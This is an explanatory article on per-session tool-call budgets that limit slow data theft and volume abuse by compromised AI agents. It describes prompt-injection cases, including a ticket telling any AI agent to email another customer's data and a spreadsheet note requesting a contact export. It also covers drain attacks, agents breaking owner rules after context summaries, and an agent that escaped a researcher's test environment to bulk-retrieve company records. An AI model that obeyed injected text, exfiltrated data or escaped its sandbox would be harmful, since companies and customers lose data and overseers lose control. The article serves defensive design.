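# Per-session tool-call budgets for AI agents: limiting slow data theft and volume abuse

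## Agents, sessions, and why checks on single calls miss slow theft

A per-session tool-call budget limits how many times an AI agent may call each tool in one run. When the agent reaches a limit, it stops and a person decides whether it may continue. The budget is meant to cap losses, so that even if an attacker steers the agent throughout the run, the agent can give away no more than the permitted number of calls multiplied by the most that one call can yield.

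Other limits on agents apply to a single action, such as the size of one message, or to a short period, such as the number of requests per minute. An attacker who takes a little data at a time can stay within both for days.

### Agents, tool calls and sessions

A large language model on its own only produces text. An agent is a language model inside a program that uses some of that text to operate other software, called tools, over many steps and usually without a person approving each one. The *AI Agent Tool Invocation* page of MITRE D3FEND, a public catalogue of attacks and defences from the American non-profit MITRE, gives examples of tools that connect an agent to other applications, to data stores inside or outside the company, and to programs that run code. An agent's tools depend on its role, the job its owner deploys it to do. A support agent may need customer records and email, while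 a research agent may need web search and somewhere to save files.

A tool call is one request by an agent to a program outside the model. The model writes a line of text with the name of a tool and its inputs, for example a request for the record of customer 1182. The surrounding program reads the line, runs the lookup and adds the result to the text the model works from. The model then writes its next step, which may be another call or a reply to the user. One task can take two calls or several hundred.

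Tools also differ in their yield per call, which is the most data or harm that a single call can produce. The yield is one record for a single-record lookup but may be the whole table for an export function.

A tool call has no effect until ordinary software carries it out, so a program outside the model can refuse it. This program, which every call must pass through, is the enforcement point. Owners also write rules into the model's instructions, but the model may stop following them during a long run. *Data Agents Under Attack* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested six agents that answer questions by querying databases. In one test, the tester filled a long session with harmless requests, then made a request that the agent's rules forbade. This worked in 0 to 64% of attempts on the four open-source agents, depending on the agent. It worked in 24% of attempts on Google's commercial BigQuery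 agent and in none on the Databricks agent. A count that a separate program keeps does not depend on how much text the model has read.

A session is one continuous run of an agent on behalf of one user or task, with a start and an end that the system records. For a support agent, it might start when a customer's ticket arrives and end when the agent or a colleague resolves it. The session is the natural unit for totals because the owner can estimate how much work one usually involves. Deciding what belongs to the same session is harder once agents restart or start other agents.

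### Prompt injection and the compromised agent

Agents read a lot of text that outsiders wrote, such as emails, tickets, web pages, and free-text database fields. The model receives this text alongside the user's request and does not reliably tell the two apart. Prompt injection exploits this by hiding instructions in content the agent reads, so that the model follows them as if the user had given them.

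Wang and colleagues illustrate it with an accounting task. A user asks an agent to reconcile the fourth-quarter figures. One cell in the table contains a note from someone outside the company, with a request to export the full customer contact list. The agent does not check where the note came from and puts the sensitive columns into its answer. The user asked for nothing improper and may not notice that anything happened.

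Support desks are exposed in the same way, because their job is to read messages from strangers. AdExchanger's *How Agentic AI Can Break In The Real World* describes a test by Aaron Costello, who leads cloud software research at the security company AppOmni. In ServiceNow, a platform companies use for support tickets, he added a line to a ticket asking any AI agent that read it to email him sensitive data from someone else's ticket. The agent meant to handle the ticket called on others to carry out the request, including one that could read customer records and one that could send email. ServiceNow replied that the system was operating as designed, then updated its documentation and warned its customers about communication between agents.

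*Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk* (Poireault, 2026) reported related weaknesses in the agents of Salesforce, whose software many companies use to store customer records. The data left through DNS, the system that translates internet names into addresses. An owner who counted only outgoing emails would have missed it, which is why the definition of an enforcement point covers every call.

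A compromised agent keeps its legitimate permissions while an attacker directs its actions, so the attacker doesn't need to steal a password or break into the database. When the agent requests a customer's record, the access check allows it because the agent has permission to read customers' records as part of its job.

Those permissions are often broader than the user's own. MITRE D3FEND's *Data from AI Services* notes that owners may give agents access to tools and data sources that users cannot reach directly. Wang and colleagues found a common cause in database agents, which in many deployments connect through one shared account. The database then cannot identify which user a query is for, so it cannot enforce rules about what that user may read.

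### How small steps pass every check

Slow-drip exfiltration is the theft of data in many small transfers, each of which looks normal when checked alone. It requires a way to read data and a way to send it out. MITRE D3FEND's *Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation* describes how an adversary can send data out through any tool that writes. The agent puts sensitive information in the tool's inputs, and the tool delivers it to an inbox, document or server that the adversary controls, as part of a seemingly legitimate action. This can happen even if the tool itself has no flaws. Besides email, the entry mentions creating or editing documents, updating customer records and generating images or video.

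The entry does not address quantity, so it does not distinguish one large transfer from thousands of small ones. D3FEND links attacks to defences through the digital objects that both involve. It has not yet defined any such objects for this technique, so it offers defenders no matching control.

Take a company with 40,000 customers and a support agent that can read the table in which it keeps them. The lookup tool returns one record per call. A second tool sends email. The company has set two limits, both of them sensible:

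- a message may contain at most 5 customer records;
- the agent may make at most 10 lookups per minute.

The first prevents the agent from mailing out the table as an attachment. The second is a rate limit, a maximum number of calls per unit of time, so the agent's allowance renews as time passes. It protects the database from overload and hinders anyone who wants the data quickly, but the company has set no limit on the total number of calls.

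Suppose an instruction in a customer's email has compromised the agent. The agent looks up a record. The access check allows the call because the agent's role permits lookups, and the rate limiter allows it because there have been fewer than ten in the current minute. After a few more lookups, the agent sends a message containing five records. The message check counts five and allows it. A filter that scans outgoing mail for personal data would find some names and addresses, but plenty of genuine support mail contains those too. A minute later, the lookup allowance is full again, and the count for the next message starts from zero.

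These checks all work as designed, but each compares only one call, one message or one minute with a fixed limit, and none tracks activity for longer than a minute. The 8,000th message therefore passes just as the first did, and by then all 40,000 records have been stolen. At ten lookups a minute, this takes 4,000 minutes, a little under three days, if nobody ends the session. A stricter rate limit would make the theft take longer but would not reduce the number of records stolen.

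One remedy is to have a person approve each step. Costello told AdExchanger that a human in the loop was the only way to fix the behaviour he had found, but acknowledged that this would undercut the automation. A budget is a compromise because it brings in a person only when it runs out. Until then, the agent works unattended, and any loss stays within a limit the owner set in advance.

### Other abuses of volume

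Theft is the main case, but a compromised agent can do other damage that grows with the number of calls, even though each call looks harmless on its own.

Mass sending is the simplest form of volume abuse. An agent with an email tool can send fraudulent messages to thousands of people from the company's own address, which gives recipients good reason to trust them. Each message has one recipient and contains no customer data, so a limit on records per message would not stop it.

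Mass record changes involve tools that alter data. MITRE D3FEND's *Data Destruction via AI Agent Tool Invocation* covers adversaries who use such a tool to destroy data and files, on particular systems or in large numbers across a network. For a support agent, the equivalent might be a tool that corrects a customer's postal address. A colleague can fix one wrong correction in a minute, but forty thousand could stop deliveries and force the company to restore its table from a backup.

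An attacker can also run up costs. Wang and colleagues use the term Drain attacks for requests that break no rule but make the agent use far more computing time or text processing than the task warrants. In one of their examples, a user asks for every transaction that may need review and tells the agent to keep refining the search until none is missed. The agent loosens a threshold and joins another table in each round, with no stopping point. Each query may cost little, but the total grows as the agent keeps running them.

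An attack counted as successful when it used more than five times the resources of comparable honest work. Two techniques that trap an agent in a long search succeeded in 76% and 80% of attempts on the Databricks agent, which had resisted most attempts to hijack it, but in only 16% and 0% on BigQuery. An agent can evidently resist one kind of abuse and still be vulnerable to another.

The tests also showed that one call can do enough harm by itself that limiting the number of calls would not help. A single query that combined two tables of 13.8 million rows each left LAMBDA, an open-source agent, unresponsive for 30 minutes.

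### An audit and three thefts

In an audit before their tests, Wang and colleagues identified eight vulnerabilities across four open-source agents (DataInterpreter, DB-GPT, DeepAnalyze and LAMBDA) and the two commercial ones. The eighth is the missing total. Every query can satisfy the systems' rules while protected data still gets out, because those rules "check one tool invocation at a time" and don't track what the agent has already disclosed.

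In one example, an attacker asks an agent for the total tax over all regions, then for the total over all regions except North, where only one taxpayer lives. Both are ordinary questions about totals, and the agent answers them. Subtracting the second answer from the first gives that taxpayer's exact bill. Database researchers have long known about this problem in systems without AI. An agent can also plan the questions itself, so the attacker may not have to work them out.

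The team tested both variants, with 25 prepared attacks for each on every system. Any unauthorised effect counted as a success.

| Who plans the queries | Four open-source agents | BigQuery | Databricks |
|---|---|---|---|
| The attacker, one at a time | 8–44% | 12% | 0% |
| The agent, from a single broad goal | 20–40% | 12% | 4% |

The 4% for Databricks is one attack out of 25. The low end of the open-source ranges does not necessarily mean good defence either, because DataInterpreter often failed to connect to the database. When the team ran DB-GPT with four different language models, the first variant succeeded in 16 to 44% of attempts, so a better model reduced the problem but did not eliminate it. Wang and colleagues conclude that leakage is "a session-level property" and that controls should track what an agent has released over the whole chain of reasoning.

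The audit covered six agents built for data analysis, so it does not establish that every product lacks a running total. The tax example needs only two queries, which no workable limit on calls would prevent. The finding does support the general point that a check that keeps no record of the session misses what accumulates over it. Actual thefts are better evidence for the narrower point that large numbers of small permitted queries cause large losses.

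The clearest of these happened at 700Credit, a Michigan company that supplies credit reports and identity checks to car dealers. According to SecurityWeek's *700Credit Data Breach Impacts 5.8 Million Individuals*, attackers compromised one of its partners in July 2025 and through that partner gained access to an interface that other companies' software used to request data. The trade newsletter Dealership Guy (2025) reports that a request with a consumer's reference number returned that person's name, address and Social Security number. The interface did not check whether the number belonged to the account making the request.

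On 25 October 2025 the attackers sent the interface millions of reference numbers, some in sequence and some random. American Banker's *How hackers stole vendor data on 6 million car buyers* reports that they obtained about 20% of the company's data in an hour and a half, before security staff noticed the anomaly and shut the interface down. The Michigan Attorney General's *Nessel Urges Consumers to Protect Their Personal Information Following 700Credit Data Breach* (2025) put the number of people affected at nearly 6 million; the two trade reports give 5.8 and 5.6 million.

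No AI agent took part, and the queries were "permitted" only in the sense that the interface accepted them. The theft was also fast, at more than 60,000 records a minute if all the records left in those ninety minutes. A rate limit of ten a minute would have stretched it over more than a year, which would have been real protection, but under the same limit an attacker could copy a table of 40,000 customers in less than three days. The lesson for the support agent is that returning one record per call did not keep the loss small, because nobody had limited how often the attackers could query the interface.

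An AI agent did make the queries at WorkOS, which sells login and security software to developers. WorkOS's *Update for October 30th, 2026 Data Security Incident* (2026) traces the incident to an agent that had escaped from a security researcher's test environment. The researcher was running ARTEX, which Help Net Security's *ARTEX goes from pentesting tool to attacker staple in three months* (2026) describes as an open-source framework in which a person sets a goal and AI agents plan and carry out the attack.

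The agent found an internal sales tool that the company had left open to the internet. It first accessed the tool on 25 October 2026, using a predictable credential meant for development work. On 30 October it retrieved records in bulk, with rapid requests that no rate limit slowed. According to a first statement in WorkOS's *October 30th, 2026 Data Security Incident* (2026), the data included business contact details and summaries of sales calls and support discussions. The researcher later confirmed deleting all of it.

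WorkOS has not published the number of requests. The case involved an outsider's agent with a weak credential, not a company's own agent following an attacker's instructions, so it is not evidence about prompt injection. It does bear on how far defenders can rely on noticing an attack. Monitoring failed to raise the alarm in time, and an employee noticed unusually high usage of a connected system five days after the first access, when the bulk retrieval had already ended. At its permitted pace, the support agent could send out its whole customer table in less time than that.

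In a third theft, between 8 and 18 August 2025, attackers used stolen access tokens belonging to Drift, Salesloft's AI chat agent, to query the Salesforce databases of companies that had connected it. These tokens let one application act inside another without a password, and the stolen ones were valid. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations. Attackers have since used the same route again. HackerOne's *Security Advisory* describes how an intruder copied the company's customer data through another supplier's connection to Salesforce.

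In the Drift case, the attackers could request thousands of records with a single query. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) includes some of the commands that Google's investigators recovered. The attackers first counted the records of each kind, then exported them, and one command requested up to 10,000 support cases. At that rate, four calls would copy a table of 40,000 customers, so a budget of fifty lookups would not protect it. The support agent's lookup tool, however, returns one record per call, so the number of records lost equals the number of calls.

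## How a fixed total limits the loss

The support agent's lookup tool returns one customer record per call. If the owner allows 25 lookups per session, an attacker who controls the agent from the first call to the last gets at most 25 records from that tool. The reasoning holds for any reading tool. Write B for the budget in calls and y for the yield per call, here the largest number of records that one call can return. The enforcement point refuses call number B + 1, so the session can lose at most

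**B × y records.**

If an agent has several tools that read data, the most it can lose is the sum of each tool's call budget multiplied by the maximum number of records per call. Suppose the support agent can also search old tickets, each search returns up to 20, and the owner allows 10 searches. Searching then adds up to 10 × 20 = 200 records to the 25 from lookups. Search accounts for most of the possible loss, despite its smaller budget, because each call can return more records.

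The bound holds for any attacker, no matter how fast or in what order the agent makes its calls, or how innocent each call looks. It also holds if nobody notices the attack, whereas a filter or an alarm helps only if it detects something wrong. The actual loss may well be smaller than the bound, since some lookups go to the honest task and others may return the same record twice.

The limit depends on two conditions. Every call must pass through the counter, because a second route to the same table has no limit. Software outside the model must also enforce y. If the tool lets the model choose how many records to request, y is the largest number the tool accepts, which can be in the thousands, as it was in the Drift thefts.

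*Isolated but Exposed* (2026) studies how a malicious tool can extract data from an agent's memory. It lists fixed caps on tool calls among the attacker's main obstacles.

### Totals and rates

Under a rate limit of r calls per minute, the loss after t minutes can reach r × y × t, and it keeps growing until the session ends. At one record per call, ten lookups a minute for eight hours gives 10 × 1 × 480 = 4,800 records, or 12% of the 40,000-record table. A budget of 25 calls per session limits the loss to 25 records, however long the session runs.

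| Time under the attacker's control | Records lost at 10 lookups a minute | Records lost with a budget of 25 |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 minutes | 25 | 25 |
| 1 hour | 600 | 25 |
| 8 hours | 4,800 | 25 |
| 24 hours | 14,400 | 25 |
| 66 hours 40 minutes | 40,000 | 25 |

A rate limit strict enough to keep an eight-hour session to 25 records would allow only one lookup every 19 minutes, which is too long for a customer to wait for an answer. A fixed total of 25 lookups gives the same protection, but lets an honest agent make them all in the first two or three minutes if the ticket needs them.

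A fixed-window rate limiter counts the calls in each clock minute and starts again from zero at the next. It is simple, but Arcjet's *Rate-limiting algorithms compared* points out that it can admit twice the limit around a boundary. With a limit of ten calls per minute, an agent could make ten calls in the last second of one minute and ten more in the first second of the next. A sliding-window limiter avoids this by counting calls over the most recent sixty seconds.

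In the description given by Upstash, a database provider, a token bucket starts with a fixed number of tokens and refills at a steady rate. Each call removes a token, and the limiter rejects calls when the bucket is empty. An agent that has been quiet for a while can therefore make a short burst of calls. The method also adds a setting to tune. Cloudflare rejected a related bucket method and chose sliding windows partly because tuning both an average rate and a burst size is difficult, according to its *How we built rate limiting capable of scaling to millions of domains*.

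The choice matters for bursts but makes little difference to slow theft. A token bucket that holds b tokens and refills at r per minute admits at most b + r × t calls over t minutes. A budget is the special case in which r is zero.

Some agent designs keep the refill. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) proposes a budget that drains while an agent holds extra permissions and refills up to a maximum. When the budget is empty, the system revokes those permissions, and it refers any request the budget cannot cover to the owner. Repeated requests use more of the budget, though this increase fades once they stop. Such a budget should interrupt honest work less often than a fixed total, because quiet periods restore it. But a patient attacker can also wait for it to refill, so it does not limit the total loss over a long enough run.

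A fixed total does not limit speed. A compromised agent could make all 25 lookups in one second, before anyone could respond to an alarm, and a few hundred agents doing so together could overload the database. Owners therefore limit both the total and the rate. *Persistent Billable State* (2026), a paper on attacks that run up an agent's bill, tests strict, moderate and relaxed settings that allow 10, 15 or 30 tool calls in total and 2, 3 or 5 in any one turn. The settings also limit the amount of text the model processes, with one limit for the whole session and a lower one for each turn.

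### What worms taught network defenders

More than twenty years ago, network defenders faced the choice between limiting totals and limiting rates when they tried to stop worms, which are programs that copy themselves from machine to machine without human help. An infected machine tries one address after another to find others it can infect, and a single attempt looks much like any other connection.

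Williamson (2002), in *Throttling Viruses*, proposed limiting how fast a machine could connect to machines it had not contacted recently, because a fast worm contacts as many different machines as it can, while a healthy computer mostly returns to the same few. Twycross and Williamson (2003), in *Implementing and testing a virus throttle*, built such a throttle. It let a machine connect freely to the five addresses it had used most recently. All other attempts waited in a queue, and once a second the throttle released the attempts for one new address. When the queue reached 100, the throttle blocked all further connections. In tests it stopped Nimda, a real worm, in under a second. Users would usually notice only a slight delay when a legitimate connection was queued.

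A worm that tries no more than one new address per second never fills the queue, and it can still try 86,400 addresses a day from each infected machine.

Sellke, Shroff and Bagchi (2005), in *Modeling and Automated Containment of Worms*, limited the total instead. In their scheme each machine may contact at most M different addresses over a period of weeks. Let p be the share of all internet addresses that belong to vulnerable machines. An infected machine that tries M random addresses then infects M × p others on average. Each of those does the same, which makes the outbreak a branching process, the standard mathematical model of a family tree in which every member has a random number of children. Such a family dies out with certainty if and only if the average number of children is at most one. The worm therefore dies out with certainty if and only if

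**M ≤ 1/p.**

The condition does not depend on speed. Code Red, a worm that spread in 2001, had about 360,000 vulnerable targets among the 4.3 billion possible addresses, which puts the limit at 11,930 attempts per machine. For the Slammer worm, which had 120,000 targets, the limit is 35,791. A machine restricted to one new address per second would still pass the Code Red limit in about three hours and twenty minutes.

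A worm that is certain to die out can still infect many machines first, so Sellke and colleagues also calculated the size of the outbreak. Starting from ten infected machines and a limit of 10,000 attempts, Code Red would infect no more than 150 machines in total with 95% probability. Halving the limit to 5,000 would reduce that figure to 27. Limits of this size hardly affect ordinary users. In a 30-day record of connections from 1,645 machines at the Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, 97% had contacted fewer than 100 addresses and the busiest about 4,000, so none would have reached a limit of 5,000. In the proposed scheme, a machine that reaches its limit leaves the network until a thorough check finds it clean.

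The proof applies to worms that choose addresses uniformly at random. It assumes that infections are independent and that the share of vulnerable machines stays constant, which is reasonable only early in an outbreak. Sellke and colleagues note that the scheme may need to be deployed everywhere to work best. The journal version (Sellke, Shroff and Bagchi, 2008) extends the model beyond uniform scanning.

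The B × y bound needs none of these assumptions, because it is only multiplication. Unlike the worm result, however, it has no threshold below which the problem dies out by itself. An attacker may steal another record with every extra lookup, so an owner must decide how much loss to accept (see "Choosing budgets for different roles").

### Caps on reading and caps on sending

Caps on reading and sending tools limit how much data a compromised agent can collect and pass on. Theft takes both steps, so the loss cannot exceed the smaller amount. If the support agent may make 25 lookups and send 4 emails with at most 5 records each, the attacker gets at most 20 records.

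The sending cap stops data from leaving, because an agent that can send nothing cannot pass it to an outsider, however much the agent has read. It also limits mass mailing, which a reading cap does not.

The sending cap is a less reliable limit on theft, though, because the number of records per message is harder to enforce. A lookup tool returns records in a known format, so ordinary software can count them. But a message is free text, and the limit of five records holds only if a filter recognises every record. *The Framing Gap* (2026) finds that checks on content fail when the agent writes the same data in another form. If the filter misses the records, the only firm limit is the size of the message. Suppose a message can hold 10,000 characters and a record takes up 100. Four messages could then carry 400 records, and the cap of 25 lookups would limit the loss instead.

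*The Framing Gap* favours checks that don't depend on recognising the data, such as a list of permitted destinations. For the support agent, the owner could allow email only to the customer who opened the ticket. This would stop the agent from emailing data to anyone else, but it wouldn't help if the customer is the attacker. Some agents also have to write to addresses that nobody can list in advance.

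Owners also find it hard to list every way data can leave. Besides email, data can leave through the reply to the customer, shared documents or DNS, as in the Salesforce case. A cap on reading still limits the loss when the owner has missed a route, provided the data was not already in the agent's context when the session began. If the owner caps both reading and sending, one mistake, either in listing the routes or in estimating how much data a lookup returns, need not expose the whole table.

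### Records, bytes and money

Calls are the easiest thing to count, but a search that finds nothing then counts the same as one that returns 20 tickets. To be safe, the owner must set the budget as if every call returned the maximum, so an honest agent may run out of calls early.

An owner can count records or bytes instead. *Agent libOS* (2026), a design for software that runs agents, keeps separate budgets for tool calls, for text the model processes, and for bytes read from files or exchanged with other programs. The size of a result is unknown until the call finishes, so the software reserves the largest amount the call could use and corrects the figure afterwards.

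These units have their own flaws. Wu (2026), in *FactGate*, notes that an average over millions of records counts as only one row, and that the number of bytes depends on how the software encodes the data. FactGate, a gateway between an agent and a database, counts distinct facts instead, including those that a query used but did not display. It does not count a fact again if the agent has already received it.

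Wu tested FactGate with a sequence of 100 queries on a small table. The database's own access rules, which check each query separately, allowed all of them. FactGate, with budgets set at about 70% of the facts that the sequence would reveal, refused the 37th query and released nothing more. Budgets for queries and rows, set at 70% in the same way, still let the agent draw on all 18 of the facts behind the answers, compared with 12 under FactGate. Queries through FactGate took 22 to 144 times as long as direct ones, and it could process only 22 of 40 test queries that a language model had written. It also doesn't limit what an attacker can infer from the facts it releases, so the tax subtraction described earlier remains possible.

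For an agent that buys things or moves funds, money is the natural unit for the budget. In *The Irreversibility Budget*, Mohammadi and Bindschaedler (2026) simulated fifty purchasing agents at a company that could tolerate $250,000 of unrecoverable loss. Each agent could place orders of up to $50,000, subject to a rate limit. When a price alert prompted all of them to buy at once, every order passed its own checks, but the combined loss averaged 2.4 times what the company could tolerate. A shared budget, reduced by the likely unrecoverable part of each order, kept the loss within the limit in all 300 runs.

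In another test, an attacker split a transfer of $1.5 million into many small ones. The separate checks let all of it through, while the shared total stopped it at $459,000 however small the pieces were. A limit on the number of calls could also have capped the loss, but crudely, because it doesn't account for the size of each order. Five orders of $50,000 add up to $250,000, so a strict owner would allow only five orders, even though a typical order in the simulation cost about $15,000.

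The weak point is the price assigned to each action. A draft order that the company can cancel costs it almost nothing, while a signed contract may cost the full amount, so the software has to price them differently. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler take prices from trusted descriptions of each tool and never from the model, which an attacker may control. If a description is wrong or out of date, the true loss can exceed the budget even when the recorded total stays within it.

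### Information, and a ledger that measures it

An agent can reveal data without returning any records. *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (2026) reports tests in which an agent that could not see a protected email field learned about the field's contents by asking how many records matched various conditions. A budget that counted records would not have limited these queries, because they returned only numbers. The leak can instead be measured in bits of information.

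In *Answer-Only Disclosure*, Yuan, Du and colleagues (2026) built a budget in that unit for a related problem. A small language model on the user's device reads a private document. A larger model in the cloud helps write the answer but should learn as little as possible about the document. It receives only the answer so far and what the user has approved, such as the question. A useful answer has to draw on the document and therefore reveals something about it. A program on the device, the leakage ledger, tracks how much has been revealed.

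The answer is generated one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, the ledger compares the probabilities the device uses to pick it, having read the document, with those that follow from the cloud model's replies alone. If the two sets of probabilities are the same, the token reveals nothing about the document and the ledger adds nothing to the total. Otherwise, it adds the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). Once the total reaches the budget for the answer, the device stops using the document and the rest of the answer follows the cloud model.

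The budget limits how likely someone is to guess a secret from the answer. Suppose the document contains a random six-digit code, which has a million possible values and so holds ln(1,000,000) ≈ 13.8 nats of information. With a budget of 4 nats, anyone who sees the answer can guess the code with a probability of at most 0.34, compared with one in a million for a blind guess. With a budget of 13.8 nats or more, the formula gives a maximum probability of 1, so it no longer limits guessing.

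When Yuan and colleagues set no budget, the median answer to a question about a private document used 10 nats, and two-thirds used 16 or less. A budget of 16 nats barely affected the quality of these answers, but it does not guarantee any protection for a six-digit code. Even a budget of 10 nats would, by the same formula, allow a guess that is right about three times in four. Limiting that chance to one in a thousand would require a budget of 0.006 nats, which leaves almost no room to use the secret. Worked solutions to maths problems with private numbers used even more, 52 to 72 nats on average, and a budget of 16 removed nearly all the benefit of reading the numbers.

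Protection in practice was better than the guarantee. The team hid a code in each of 48 documents and asked for each code directly. Without a budget, 46 of the answers contained the code, while none did with a budget of 4 or 16 nats. The 16-nat result is only an observation from 48 attempts, and a cleverer attempt might succeed.

The method needs the probabilities behind every token, which commercial AI services do not always provide, and it does not account for what the timing of messages might reveal. The charges also add up across answers about the same document. Four answers at 4 nats each total 16 nats, which makes the guarantee for the code vacuous, so Yuan and colleagues recommend keeping one ledger per document. Tool-call budgets have the same weakness when an attacker can start many sessions (see "Which runs share one budget").

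## How the limit is counted and enforced outside the model

The bound of B × y records holds only if the enforcement point always refuses call B + 1. A counter outside the model is simple to build, but depending on a few details, a budget of 25 lookups may allow many more than 25.

### One call, step by step

Suppose the support agent has made 11 of its 25 lookups and the model generates a call to look up customer 1182. The enforcement point first identifies the session, the agent's role and the tool. It takes the session and role from the connection the platform set up when it started the agent. If it took them from the model's text, a compromised agent could claim a role with a larger budget.

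*If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* describes an enforcement point called Out-of-Band Policy Enforcement (OBPE), which is built on the same principle. The platform attaches the agent's identity outside the inputs the agent controls, and the database password stays behind the enforcement point. Removing a tool from the list the model reads does not protect the tool if it still accepts calls.

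The enforcement point then reads the counter for this session and tool, which is at 11, and raises it to 12 before forwarding the call. Because it counts first, a crash between the two steps wastes one lookup from the agent's budget instead of leaving a call uncounted. When the tool replies, the enforcement point records the outcome and passes the result to the agent. Once the counter reaches 25, the enforcement point refuses the next lookup and pauses the session until a person decides how to proceed.

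```
handle(call, connection):
    session, role = identity attached to the connection
    if the role lacks this tool, or the inputs are malformed:
        log and refuse                      # no unit spent

    n = number of items requested           # usually 1

    in one indivisible step on the counter store:
        if a result is stored for (session, call.key):
            status = "repeat"
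        else if used[session, tool] + n > budget[role, tool]:
            status = "over"
        else:
            used[session, tool] += n
            status = "reserved"

    if the store gave no clear answer:  log and refuse
    if status is "repeat":  return the stored result
    if status is "over":    log, refuse and pause the session

    forward the call and wait up to the time limit
    store and log the outcome: result, failure or unknown
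    return the outcome to the agent
```

Checks of this kind add little delay. *AGENTCAP* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) describes a gateway that checks a signed permission, including its remaining call budget, before each call. The median check took 0.08 milliseconds.

### Failures, retries and batches

The pseudocode deducts one unit from the budget for each item in every request it forwards, whether or not the request succeeds. This keeps the bound exact, but an honest agent sometimes loses budget on requests that produce nothing.

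A failed call still counts toward the budget. Its error message can reveal information, such as that no customer has a certain number, and a tool may fail after it has acted. If failed calls didn't count, a compromised agent could keep testing customer numbers for as long as the session lasted. An owner whose tools often fail can set a slightly larger budget. Calls that the enforcement point rejects before forwarding don't count, because they never reach the tool.

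After a timeout, the enforcement point cannot determine whether the tool acted, so the call still counts against the budget and a retry uses another unit. Retrying an email could also deliver it twice. *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems* (Peng and Wu, 2026) handles repeated requests with an idempotency key, a label that stays the same when a program resends a request. A tool that supports these keys acts only once on requests with the same key. If the first attempt succeeded but its reply never reached the agent, the enforcement point returns the stored result without using another unit. The session gains no data that the tool had not already released to it.

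One call may also request several items. A lookup with a list of five customer numbers uses five units, or the tool can refuse lists. If only three units are left, the enforcement point refuses the whole batch and pauses the session, as it does for any call that would exceed the budget. A search counts as one unit however many records it returns, because the bound is already calculated from the maximum.

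When the counter store is down, the enforcement point must refuse every call that needs it. OBPE likewise blocks a call if it cannot establish the agent's identity, load the policy or evaluate it. This means an outage also stops honest agents, and an attacker who can overload the store can halt the support desk. Letting calls through would be worse, because the same attacker could then disable every budget at once.

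The counts also have to survive a restart of the store. If an administrator restores it from an hour-old backup, the counters lose the last hour of calls and open sessions can exceed their limits, so it is safest to end those sessions.

### A budget written in the prompt

A limit written only in the agent's instructions, such as "make no more than 25 lookups", relies on the model to keep count and stop, even when an email it has just read contains instructions to continue. A compromised agent follows the attacker's instructions instead, so the limit fails when the owner most needs it. It can also fail without an attacker, because the rule may disappear from the text the model works from.

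Long sessions produce more text than a model can process at once, so many agent programs periodically replace the older part with a short summary, a step developers call compaction. In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) measured how often agents broke a rule after compaction. Each test session began with a rule, such as a ban on purchases above $100 or on emails to anyone outside the company, followed by harmless work and then a request that the rule forbade. Software checked the agent's final tool call for the forbidden action. Chen ran nine tasks three times on each of seven models under seven conditions, a total of 1,323 sessions.

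No model broke a rule while the full text was in view. After one summary, the agents broke the rule in 30% of sessions, with rates ranging from zero for GLM-5.1 to 59% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5. For the $100 spending limit, the rule most similar to a tool-call budget, the rate rose by 43 percentage points.

The summaries caused most of this. Chen found no violations when the summary included the rule, but a 38% violation rate when it left the rule out. Even GLM-5.1 broke the rule in 53% of attempts when it worked from a summary written by DeepSeek. Violations rose by 50 points for company-specific rules, but by only 6 points for rules that models tend to follow anyway, such as not disclosing a customer's Social Security number. A call budget is company-specific, and it also requires the model to remember how many calls it has made, which Chen did not test.

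With three of the models and the five company-specific rules, Chen then varied where the rule stood.

| Where the rule stood | Rise in violations after a summary |
|---|---|
| System message | 0 points |
| User's instruction | 50 points |
| Agent's stored memory | 45 points |
| Output of a tool | 33 points |

The system message holds the operator's standing instructions, and here the program kept it whole while summarising the rest. Chen gave rules outside the system message the same protection by copying them back word for word after every summary. This reduced violations to zero and added about 47 tokens. But when a forged message made it appear that the operator had withdrawn the rule, the agents broke it in 17% of attempts, or 10% when a label said that nothing in the conversation could override it.

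Even a rule that stays in view works only if the model obeys it. The tests of OBPE compared agents with and without six data-handling rules in the prompt, on mock versions of two business systems. With the rules, the share of answers that contained an exact protected value fell from 27.5% to 3.7%. The rules changed the agents' actions much less. Protected data still reached the model in 52.1% of trials, down from 55.1%, and agents completed forbidden changes in 5.5%, down from 8.1%. Adding OBPE reduced both figures to zero. The share of tasks that agents fulfilled also fell, from 79.1% to 60.9%, but the test set deliberately included many requests that the policy restricted.

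Telling the model its budget is still useful alongside the external counter, because an honest agent can then plan its lookups.

### Two calls and one unit left

Agents often make several calls at once. Suppose the support agent has used 24 of its 25 lookups and sends two more at the same moment. The enforcement point handles them in parallel, reads a count of 24 for each, and allows both. It then writes 25 to the store twice, so the store shows 25 lookups when the agent has made 26.

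This is a race condition, an error that depends on the timing of simultaneous operations. If ten calls arrive together at the start of a session, all ten may read 0 and write 1. If every later group of ten calls overlaps in the same way, the counter rises by one for every ten calls, and a budget of 25 allows 250 lookups.

To prevent this race, the enforcement point combines the check and the update in one instruction to the store, which adds one only if the result is at most 25. The store carries out such instructions one at a time, so only one of the two calls gets the last unit. The lookups can still run in parallel. If there are several copies of the enforcement point, they must all use the same store. Four copies with their own counters would allow 100 lookups, and a copy that reads from a delayed replica of the store would bring the race back.

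Peng and Wu study a harder version, in which a rule depends on a shared quantity that the action itself changes. Suppose a team may spend 10 credits a day and has spent 9. Two agents each transfer one credit, from different accounts. Both transfers pass the check against the total of 9, and the team ends the day at 11. Locking the accounts would not help, because the transfers conflict only through the team's total.

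Their prototype, MasuGate, uses the rule and a description of the tool to work out which shared totals a decision depends on. It locks those totals, evaluates the rule, carries out the action and updates the totals before releasing them. The calls could therefore have produced the same results by running one at a time, each checked against the true total at that moment. Actions that depend on other totals can go ahead in the meantime. For actions that have to wait, MasuGate can instead reserve part of the total so that no other call can use it.

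In one test, 256 transfers competed for a budget with room for 50. When the check and the update were separate steps, about 79 went through on average. About 81 went through when Cedar, an Amazon Web Services (AWS) language for access rules, made the decision from a total the application supplied. MasuGate allowed exactly 50 in every run.

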